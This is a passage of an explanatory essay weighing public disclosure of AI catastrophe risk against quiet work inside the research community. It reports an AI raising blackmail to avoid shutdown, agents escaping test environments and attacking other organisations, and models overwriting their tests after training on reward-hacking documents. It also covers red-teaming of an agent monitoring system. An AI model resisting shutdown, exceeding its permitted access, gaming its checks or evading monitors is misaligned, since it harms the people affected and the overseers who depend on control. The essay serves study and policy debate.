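# Whether to Disclose AI Risk Publicly or Keep Concerns Within the Research Community

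## The choice between warning the public and working quietly

People who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have to decide whom to tell. In this debate, a catastrophe means mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Those who are worried can warn the public, hoping that voters and governments will force a change of course, or they can raise the matter only with researchers, company managers and perhaps a few officials, and try to fix the problem there.

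Disclosure means telling people outside the AI research community that AI may cause such a catastrophe, or giving them evidence for it. Quiet work means technical research, internal persuasion and confidential briefings, done without seeking public attention. The definitions overlap, because someone who briefs a minister in confidence tells an outsider while avoiding publicity. Many real decisions fall in or near that overlap.

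For most of the field's history, those who favored working quietly prevailed. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly discussed the risks among themselves for years. They feared that public or political attention might set off a race to build the systems that worried them.

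### Who has to decide, and why they are worried

The decision falls first on employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It also falls on the heads of those companies, outside evaluators who test the models, and non-profit organisations that study the risk. Some people have faced it in several of these roles. Jeffrey Ladish left a security job at the developer Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that, a couple of years after founding a non-profit for this work, Ladish decided there was now plenty of such research but too few people to explain it to the public.

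Their worry starts with how developers make AI systems. Developers adjust a large network step by step until its outputs score well, rather than writing in its goals line by line, so they cannot be sure what the finished system is aiming at. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), a strategy document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, compared this to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that made copies of themselves, but it produced humans who pursue things that used to go along with reproduction. They eat ice cream and use birth control, for example. A powerful AI might likewise end up with aims that only resemble the ones its makers trained for, and might be too capable for anyone to correct. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of preventing this.

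Some of the people closest to the work see a high risk of failure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) compared that figure with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. These are opinions, and nobody can check them against past cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in spring 2026 that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent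 danger to humanity. They think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world.

A person can decide whether to warn the public without settling that dispute. Even a 5 percent chance of extinction makes silence hard to justify, but at odds that low, a warning that backfires could make things worse.

### The ladder of audiences

Between telling nobody and telling everybody there are at least six audiences. They form a rough ladder, from the narrowest to the widest.

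| Audience | What it can do with a warning | What the speaker risks |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Check the reasoning and join the research | Very little, but also very little effect |
| Company management | Delay a release, pay for safety work, change a policy | Standing at work, and a polite refusal |
| Outside evaluators | Test the claim on the model itself | Exposing company secrets |
| Government, in confidence | Demand information, prepare rules, use security powers | Officials who see a strategic prize in place of a danger |
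| Readers of published papers | Repeat the work and build on it | Helping rivals, who read the same papers |
| The press and the wider public | Put pressure on every other audience at once | Control over the wording and over political associations |

Sharing a concern more widely reaches more people with the power to force a change, but gives the speaker less control over what happens to the message. It also usually can't be undone. An engineer who has told only a manager can still go to a journalist later, but not the other way around.

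Other people can also move a disclosure from one rung to the next. Anthropic published a research paper, the fifth rung, on a test in which a chatbot faced with being switched off raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, took the result to the sixth rung with a YouTube video that flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the paper, and the video drew 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

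Campaigners now pay to reach a mass audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel across 2025 and 2026, against 1.6 million for a single video it paid an established creator to make. Most people who worry about AI neither run campaigns of that kind nor stay silent. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, stayed in his job and wrote publicly in September 2026, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023, was another intermediate option. Its single sentence named the risk of extinction as a global priority without giving evidence or asking for any particular law. The organisers kept it short because they thought people found the most severe risks hard to raise.

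What to disclose and whom to tell are separate choices. A person can state a concern publicly while keeping the technical evidence behind it confidential.

### What the decision-maker has to estimate

Choosing a rung means making four estimates, none of which rests on good data.

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In AI, the usual fear is that a finding about safety will also help someone build a stronger system. MIRI illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which shows how large the error can be. It does not speed up computation, and an alignment idea of that kind would be safe to share with everyone. Probability theory cannot by itself sort pictures of cats, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and an alignment idea of that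 kind could lead to more capable AI years later. Nobody can reliably tell which kind of idea they have when they discover it. A plain statement that AI may be dangerous does not include technical ideas of this sort, so the hazard has to be judged separately for each piece of information.

Rival developers will react as well. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to cut safety work to finish first. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation Nolan reported, described colleagues who understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no competitor would behave as responsibly. News that one company is close to a breakthrough could increase that pressure, while news that the breakthrough is dangerous could reduce it if each company would like to slow down but doesn't want to do so alone. In *Pacing consensus*, the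 writer Robin Sloan (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. A single warning often carries both kinds of news, because saying that AI may soon overpower humanity implies that it may soon be enormously powerful.

Experienced people disagree about how the public and lawmakers respond to warnings about AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demands their evidence didn't justify, and that a backlash was bound to follow. MIRI drew nearly the opposite lesson from 2023. Its staff found the public and policymakers more receptive than they had expected. At a United States Senate forum that year, the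 majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom while senators and their aides took notes. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and MIRI campaigns to stop its development, so neither is neutral. A decision-maker also has to consider whether attention will lead to action, since a senator's interest at a forum may not lead to a law.

What quiet work would have achieved in the meantime may be the hardest of the four questions to answer, because an official or manager who changes course after a private conversation seldom says why. The answer depends heavily on time, since a research programme that needs fifteen years is worth little to someone who expects dangerous systems in five. It also depends on whether insiders have the standing to be heard. Transformer describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose biggest complaints about their own field were that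 its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. One respondent, the researcher Richard Ngo, thought the field had put too much weight on fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image, and said outsiders have trouble telling good intentions from an ordinary pursuit of power.

### MIRI's closed research and its public campaign

MIRI is a useful case because it has both warned the public and worked quietly, and explained each choice in writing. According to its own timeline, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years he dropped that assumption, and the organisation turned to alignment.

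In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful, if only because it would provide data on what happens when a group does this.

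MIRI had several reasons for secrecy besides the information hazard. It reported that its researchers shied away from ideas that might help AI developers, and that they thought more freely at retreats and in rooms where everyone knew nothing would leave. Secrecy let them have an idea first and worry about its safety later. They also thought outsiders were missing little. MIRI compared its current work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could skip while they waited for James Clerk Maxwell to distil the matter into equations. Waiting also let MIRI, among other things, choose later which groups should see a given result, such as the public or only other closed research teams.

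MIRI expected more difficulty in hiring, raising money and getting criticism from scientists elsewhere, and it described these drawbacks as substantial. Delaying publication also leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that someone else has already spent months finding the same thing.

MIRI's 2018 policy covered technical results, not public warnings about AI risk. MIRI took a milder position on public outreach. It thought outreach could be very valuable, but that outreach already made up the large majority of the world's safety-motivated research activity and that MIRI's own people were better at research.

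MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this private research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The data Clark hoped for are therefore hard to interpret. Secrecy may have helped with a problem that was too hard anyway, or the lack of outside criticism may have let a bad approach continue for too long. There is no public version of the project to compare it with.

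By March 2023, ChatGPT had made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. That month Yudkowsky published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably now rank above research. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its public statements had given it more hope of government action. It wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

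By May, MIRI's explicit aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it intended to say so bluntly. It argued that other organisations were already taking a diplomatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their message in public. It also believed that audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvring, and that a softened message would not persuade anyone to take steps as drastic as a shutdown. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings. It asked people who had long known about the risk, but had discussed it only with other insiders, to start talking to their friends and families.

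One MIRI colleague, Lisa, disagreed. In a note to the January update, she wrote that she expected more from influencing decision-makers at the AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter on the same update warned that if MIRI based its public case on alignment being very hard, and the next few years then brought progress, or something most people could not tell from progress, it might lose the credibility it needed for any other message.

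MIRI's 2018 and 2024 positions differ less in principle than they seem to. Between them, MIRI lowered its estimate of what quiet research could achieve and raised its estimate of how receptive the public would be. The information hazard matters less to the new policy because MIRI is now spreading an argument that AI is dangerous, which is separate from its unpublished research ideas. The change makes most sense for someone who agrees with MIRI that carrying on as before will probably end in catastrophe, since a warning that backfires would then do little additional harm. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent has much more to lose from a campaign that speeds up the race, and could reasonably look at the same events of 2023 and choose a less public approach.

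### The position in December 2026

Since then, the heads of the companies have begun to say publicly much of what insiders once said in private. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if alignment researchers used the time well. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) brought that passage to a general audience.

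The fear of an AI catastrophe is already public, so someone at a frontier developer who stays quiet about sharing it is no longer keeping a secret. They still face narrower choices about what to disclose, when, and to whom. The August 2026 risk report linked in Amodei's essay is redacted, so someone at Anthropic had to decide which evidence the public could see. OpenAI made a different sort of choice in September when it told reporters, during a briefing on a mathematical result, that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, which is news that competitors can use at least as well as citizens can.

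The audience may also be a foreign government. Amodei, who published a second essay on 30 November, still regarded a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Eli Lifland (2026) replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

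## Sorting what could be disclosed

A warning about AI usually mixes several kinds of information, and some are much more dangerous to spread than others. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer believes the company's newest model will soon do most of the company's research, and that nobody there knows how to keep such a model under control. The engineer could make the general argument that machines more capable than people may escape human control. They could also describe a test in which the model deceived its operators, quote the model's scores, explain the training technique behind them, estimate when the model will be able to work without researchers, or report that managers skipped a safety check they had promised.

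A concern about AI risk can include several kinds of information: general arguments for danger, evidence that a model behaves dangerously, capability results, methods, forecasts of timing, and facts about a company's conduct. The first step is to separate them, because an engineer who treats them as a single secret has to choose between revealing a training technique to rivals and saying nothing.

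Capability information covers what a developer's AI can do, how the developer made it, and how close the developer is to a goal. Risk information covers how likely AI is to cause harm and how well people can prevent it. The training technique is capability information and the general argument is risk information, but a forecast that AI will soon run its own research is both.

### Bostrom's types of information hazard

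*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, catalogues the ways true information can do harm. It sorts them first by the form in which the information is transmitted. It does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or compare them with the benefits of knowledge.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In AI, the obvious example is the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware could run. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just the news that something is possible, which may be all a capable reader needs to work out the rest. OpenAI's announcement in September that it was training a much more powerful model revealed no techniques, but competitors could infer that OpenAI thought the investment worthwhile.

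Attention hazards arise even when the information is already public. People who want to do harm have many possible methods to consider, and public discussion of the worst vulnerabilities narrows their search. Al-Qaeda, for instance, started looking into biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. The hazard depends on how much attention the idea already has. By late 2026 hardly anyone needs a warning to learn that AI is powerful, so one more general argument adds little hazard. A detailed account of how a model evaded its developer's monitoring is more hazardous because it could point an attacker to a weakness they had overlooked.

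Bostrom's other forms are easier to miss:

- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as the way a company organises thousands of AI agents to do research.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the speaker. Bostrom noted that some subjects attract cranks, so serious academics avoid them to protect their reputations. AI catastrophe was such a subject for years.
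- An evocation hazard comes from vivid presentation. The YouTube video with "murder" in its title relied on the same effect.

The paper also sorts hazards by the harm they do. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival learns something and grows stronger, even if the rival means no harm. An enemy hazard is the same risk from a hostile party. A commitment hazard is the risk that learning something makes a promise less believable. For example, if a developer has promised to pause at a certain danger level and then learns that a competitor is only weeks behind, the promise becomes harder to keep and harder for others to believe. A knowing-too-much hazard is the risk that knowledge makes its holder a target. For example, lawyers or foreign spies might target an employee who has seen alarming test results.

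Bostrom used the example of military research to show that a leader can lose by moving too fast. If secrets leak faster when the gap between two countries is wider, new inventions extend the lead only briefly and bring both countries sooner to more destructive weapons. In that case the leader should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning would apply to a frontier developer whose methods reach competitors within months, so it can protect the public by doing less of the risky research as well as by keeping the results secret.

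Concealment can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A rival who sees a developer guarding a particular result may guess that it is valuable.

### What Bostrom concluded about openness

The 2011 catalogue left out the benefits of sharing, which matter just as much to someone deciding what to release. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom weighed the benefits and harms of sharing AI information. He considered how openness affects the problem of making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the problem of making sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. He reached separate conclusions for different kinds of information.

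Bostrom most favoured openness about safety techniques and risk analysis, calling it "unambiguously good" if it did not reveal too much else. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety relative to performance, since everyone shares the benefits of safety while a developer keeps much of the profit from performance. The main objection is that safety techniques often do reveal something else. Training models on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to align them, also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

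Publishing science and source code worried Bostrom more, at least in the final stages of development. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, a developer with a year's lead can wait and still finish first, but one with a month's lead risks being overtaken. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. Similarly, if safety measures make a system run a hundred times slower, only a developer far ahead can use them and stay in front.

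The main objection to secrecy is that it could let a small group keep the benefits or power of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best protection was for as many people as possible to have AI. Bostrom agreed that openness would make such a monopoly less likely but doubted that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. Developers who share code may also share its flaws, so their systems could all fail in the same way.

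Bostrom added that timing matters, since code released decades before dangerous AI arrives will have spread widely by then anyway. A developer could therefore publish early and stop later. But if everyone knows it may stop, its openness is no longer a believable promise to share the eventual benefits. When the paper appeared, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest methods at conferences. The case for publishing methods is weaker now than in 2017, because several developers are using AI to speed up their own research.

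The verdict also depends on how much weight future generations get. Nearly 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today might accept extra risk to get AI's medical benefits sooner. Someone who weighs future generations equally would care more about avoiding extinction.

Bostrom saw both benefits and risks in openness about AI capabilities and expected progress. It would help governments and societies prepare, draw more money into safety work if the danger looked close, and show a government when to take over a leading project. In some formal models, though, knowing where competitors stand makes a race more dangerous. He considered telling only selected audiences but did not settle whom to include. Some people fear that wide public involvement would produce "more heat than light", as they think happened with genetically modified crops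 in Europe. Others think it wrong to leave such large decisions to programmers, executives and officials.

Bostrom generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. Such openness helps projects whose goals many people share. It can also make competitors less afraid of losing, and a competitor that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut safety work. But any developer can state attractive goals. Outsiders need a way to check whether the developer acts on them, so facts about its conduct matter more than its published principles.

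*The Weapon of Openness* (Arthur Kantrowitz, 1989) makes a broader case against secrecy, about national security rather than AI. Kantrowitz argued that secret projects gradually lose their ability to make good decisions. Outside experts cannot point out mistakes, and insiders who disagree cannot call on them for support, so people settle technical disputes by politics. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which can spread to later projects in the same organisation. Kantrowitz argued that secrecy can still work briefly in an emergency, because people keep the habits they learned in the open. That would explain the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

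Kantrowitz gave few examples, and some others count against him. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing, and the US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking technique, years before academics published it. Secrecy clearly has drawbacks, but nobody has shown that they keep growing until they outweigh the benefits. If Bostrom is right about feedback, though, secrecy should harm safety work most. Customers will tell a company when its product performs badly, but a company that is wrong about the safety of an unreleased model may not find out until it is too late.

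### Questions to ask about each part

These arguments lead to four questions about each part of a message. Who could use it to do harm or speed up the race? How soon would they find it anyway? Does the warning still make sense without the method? Can anyone undo the release? The table gives rough answers to the first three for a typical case in late 2026.

| Part of the message | Who could misuse it | How soon they would find it anyway | Whether the warning needs it |
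|---|---|---|---|
| General arguments for danger | Almost nobody directly | They already have it | Yes |
| Evidence of dangerous behaviour | Attackers, if it includes exact instructions | When others test similar models | Usually, in outline |
| Capability results | Rival developers and states | At release, or when a rival catches up | Often, but a rough figure may do |
| Methods | Rival developers | Anything from weeks to years | Rarely |
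| Forecasts of timing | Rivals and investors | Partly visible in public trends | Often, but a range of dates may do |
| Facts about company conduct | Few people, unless they expose a security weakness | Perhaps never | When the warning concerns that company |

The answer to the fourth question is nearly always no, but some information stays harmful much longer than the rest. A forecast goes out of date, and a software flaw stops mattering once everyone has installed the fix, but a good training method may stay useful for years. Doubtful cases therefore call for waiting, or for staged disclosure, which means informing wider audiences in steps, with a date or condition set for each.

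The second question is also easy to answer in a self-serving way. Someone can justify publishing by claiming that others would soon have found the result, or justify secrecy by claiming that they never would have. It helps to ask a person with no stake in the result, ideally one who knows what competitors are doing.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic faced these questions with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that programmers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

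Anthropic withheld the details of the other flaws, most of which still had no fix. For some, it published cryptographic hashes of the full reports. These are short codes that anyone can later check against the reports to confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hashes. It also gave large technology companies and maintainers of important software access to the model, so they could repair their products before attackers had similar tools.

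Within days, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the threat. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and reported that it could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done in the institute's tests.

Officials and banks could see that they had a problem without knowing how Anthropic had trained Mythos or where the unrepaired flaws were. Attackers and competitors also learned from the announcement that AI could now do this work, which is an idea hazard, but they would probably have learned that soon from other models. Defenders would have lost time if Anthropic had said nothing. Officials were responding to a familiar danger whose likely victims were banks and software companies, so their reaction is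 weak evidence of how they would respond to a warning about human extinction.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about why Mythos had improved so much. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's progress, quoted Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic considered its interviews with the researchers involved the most direct evidence for this, but called them the piece "we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details would reveal sensitive research. It had told external reviewers more. The explanation matters to outsiders because gains made by humans are less alarming than gains made by AI improving its successors.

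A staff survey about the model raised a similar problem. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety organisation Redwood Research asked what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. It also wanted Anthropic to state and justify its own view of the speed-up, even if it had to redact some of the evidence. Publishing the survey question would have helped competitors very little.

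### METR's redacted assessment

The evidence about AI speeding up AI research became much more detailed in November, when METR, an independent non-profit that tests frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the project, interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

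METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining many test scores, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR called this substantially uncertain.

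Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

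Readers outside the company therefore cannot check the conclusion. They can examine the public index, but METR relied heavily on other evidence, much of which it thought could plausibly be read in several ways. Outside researchers might have interpreted some of it differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator therefore cannot simply check a company's claims against an agreed standard, and a field that relies on private judgements will struggle to develop one.

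The redactions also make it harder to tell what will happen next. An acceleration that will soon run into a shortage of computing power calls for a different response from one that will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, and regretted that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part a government would most need for planning, but a competitor could also use it to decide where to invest.

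Less detail can also change the impression a reader gets. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from data in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Replacing "not yet by a factor of 2" with "about 2, and possibly more" would have done Anthropic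 almost no harm and revealed very little to competitors.

Readers also have to trust the evaluator more. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's openness about this is reassuring but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

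In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models would act against their instructions or their makers' intentions, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed this METR review or removed any part of it, but redacted nothing. This is consistent with the distinction between risk information and capability information. However, the October review was lighter and based only on the company's internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets.

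The argument over the November assessment has reached the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter dated 4 December, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

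Byrne has the better argument on that narrow point. White gave a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. A confidential reading would let someone outside the company judge whether the safety reason is sound. It could lead to a leak, but it would be much less risky than publication. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress use its power to demand the full report as well.

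Mowshowitz wrote that the redacted version still led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and he was surprised that they had not expected this already. The headline figure was enough to alarm people, but readers need the missing evidence to judge how well founded the alarm is and how to respond.

### Whether warnings teach AI to misbehave

Developers train AI models on text, much of it from the internet, that includes articles and stories about AI deceiving people or seizing power. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. In Bostrom's terms this would be a template hazard, because the model would be copying a bad example. If the effect is large, it is a reason to keep even general arguments that AI is dangerous out of public view.

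Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested part of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task properly. The researchers generated one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and another claiming that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. After further training on the first set, models flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Training on the second set left these behaviours unchanged or reduced them. Ordinary safety training then removed the most serious misbehaviour, though some milder effects remained.

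Cameron Tice and colleagues went further in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), varying the text about AI used to train models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers then gave them questions about situations in which an AI could act well or badly. A model trained on ordinary data chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised that to just over half, while filtering out text about AI lowered it to a little under a third. Adding documents about AI behaving well had the largest effect, lowering it to 9 percent. Later safety training reduced the differences but did not remove them.

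The effect is therefore real, at least in these experiments. But the researchers used many documents written for the purpose, whereas a single essay or news report makes up a tiny share of a model's training data. The tests also measured answers to written questions, which may not predict what a much larger model would do as an agent with real tools.

The results are a poor argument for silence. Decades of science fiction and many thousands of articles about AI risk are already online, so one person's decision not to publish would change the training data very little. Developers can change it a great deal because they choose what goes into training. In Tice's experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Filtering may also make a model less useful for safety research, because the model would know little about AI risk, but a developer can leave another model unfiltered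 for that purpose.

Writers should take more care with text that a model could use as instructions, such as the exact design of a safety test or a working method for avoiding a monitor. They can share this text privately, or publish it with a marker string that developers can use to exclude the document from training. The marker works only if developers respect it, so private sharing is safer for the most sensitive details.

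## What quiet work can achieve and where it fails

A public warning is worth its risks only if it would do more good than quiet work could. An engineer who never speaks to the press can still run experiments, write to managers or talk to an official.

Technical research reduces risk if it finds a way to make models safer or to detect unsafe ones, and developers then use it. People inside a frontier developer can try to influence everyday decisions, such as how closely to monitor a test or whether to delay a release. Confidential advice gives officials information and workable proposals before they need them. All three approaches depend on other people acting on the work, and those people can decline.

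Research has had at least one large success, since developers adopted training on human feedback without any public campaign. But that method also improved their products, so its adoption is weak evidence that they would adopt a safety method that was expensive or slowed them down. MIRI's closed research never produced a method for developers to accept or reject.

### The case for discretion

The case for discretion rests on four claims. A few people make the important decisions. They listen to advisers they trust. A private conversation leaves room for uncertainty and follow-up questions, which a headline usually doesn't. And a public campaign loses both that trust and that nuance, so anyone who may need them later should avoid publicity now.

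At OpenAI, quiet work does seem to require convincing only a few people, which sounds much easier than convincing a parliament. Employees told The New York Times that two executives, president Greg Brockman and security chief Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

Private criticism has had some effect at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents, then gave OpenAI's staff a 61-page internal report. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed every reported flaw affecting its production safeguards,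 though METR has not checked this. The work wasn't entirely quiet, because METR published an account in October, and OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to make repairs, since its agents had hacked into other companies that summer.

### The warnings that OpenAI executives dismissed

Two OpenAI employees raised a similar problem with top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments. In emails, they said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards. Its models later attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and several other organisations. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, published the story on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard ran a shortened version,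 *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them, but accepted that it needs to improve faster. Independent security researchers also said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws that had let them read employees' internal messages.

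The emails are an awkward case for supporters of discretion because the employees did what those supporters recommend. They took a specific problem to people who could fix it, months in advance. The executives weighed the problem against a release date and chose to keep the date. When a few people make the decisions, an insider has fewer people to persuade but nobody else in the company to turn to if they refuse.

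The story can't show how often this happens, because journalists are much more likely to hear about ignored warnings that came true than about warnings that managers acted on or that proved groundless. No one has shown that closer monitoring would have prevented the attacks, although it is plausible.

It is also unclear why OpenAI finally changed course. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the company's pause in training its most capable models to 25 September, four days before the story about the emails appeared. By then several companies had publicly disclosed break-ins by their agents, and Amodei had called for a slowdown. The private warning had failed, but too much happened between it and the pause to attribute the pause to publicity alone.

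### Trust, nuance and the cost of publicity

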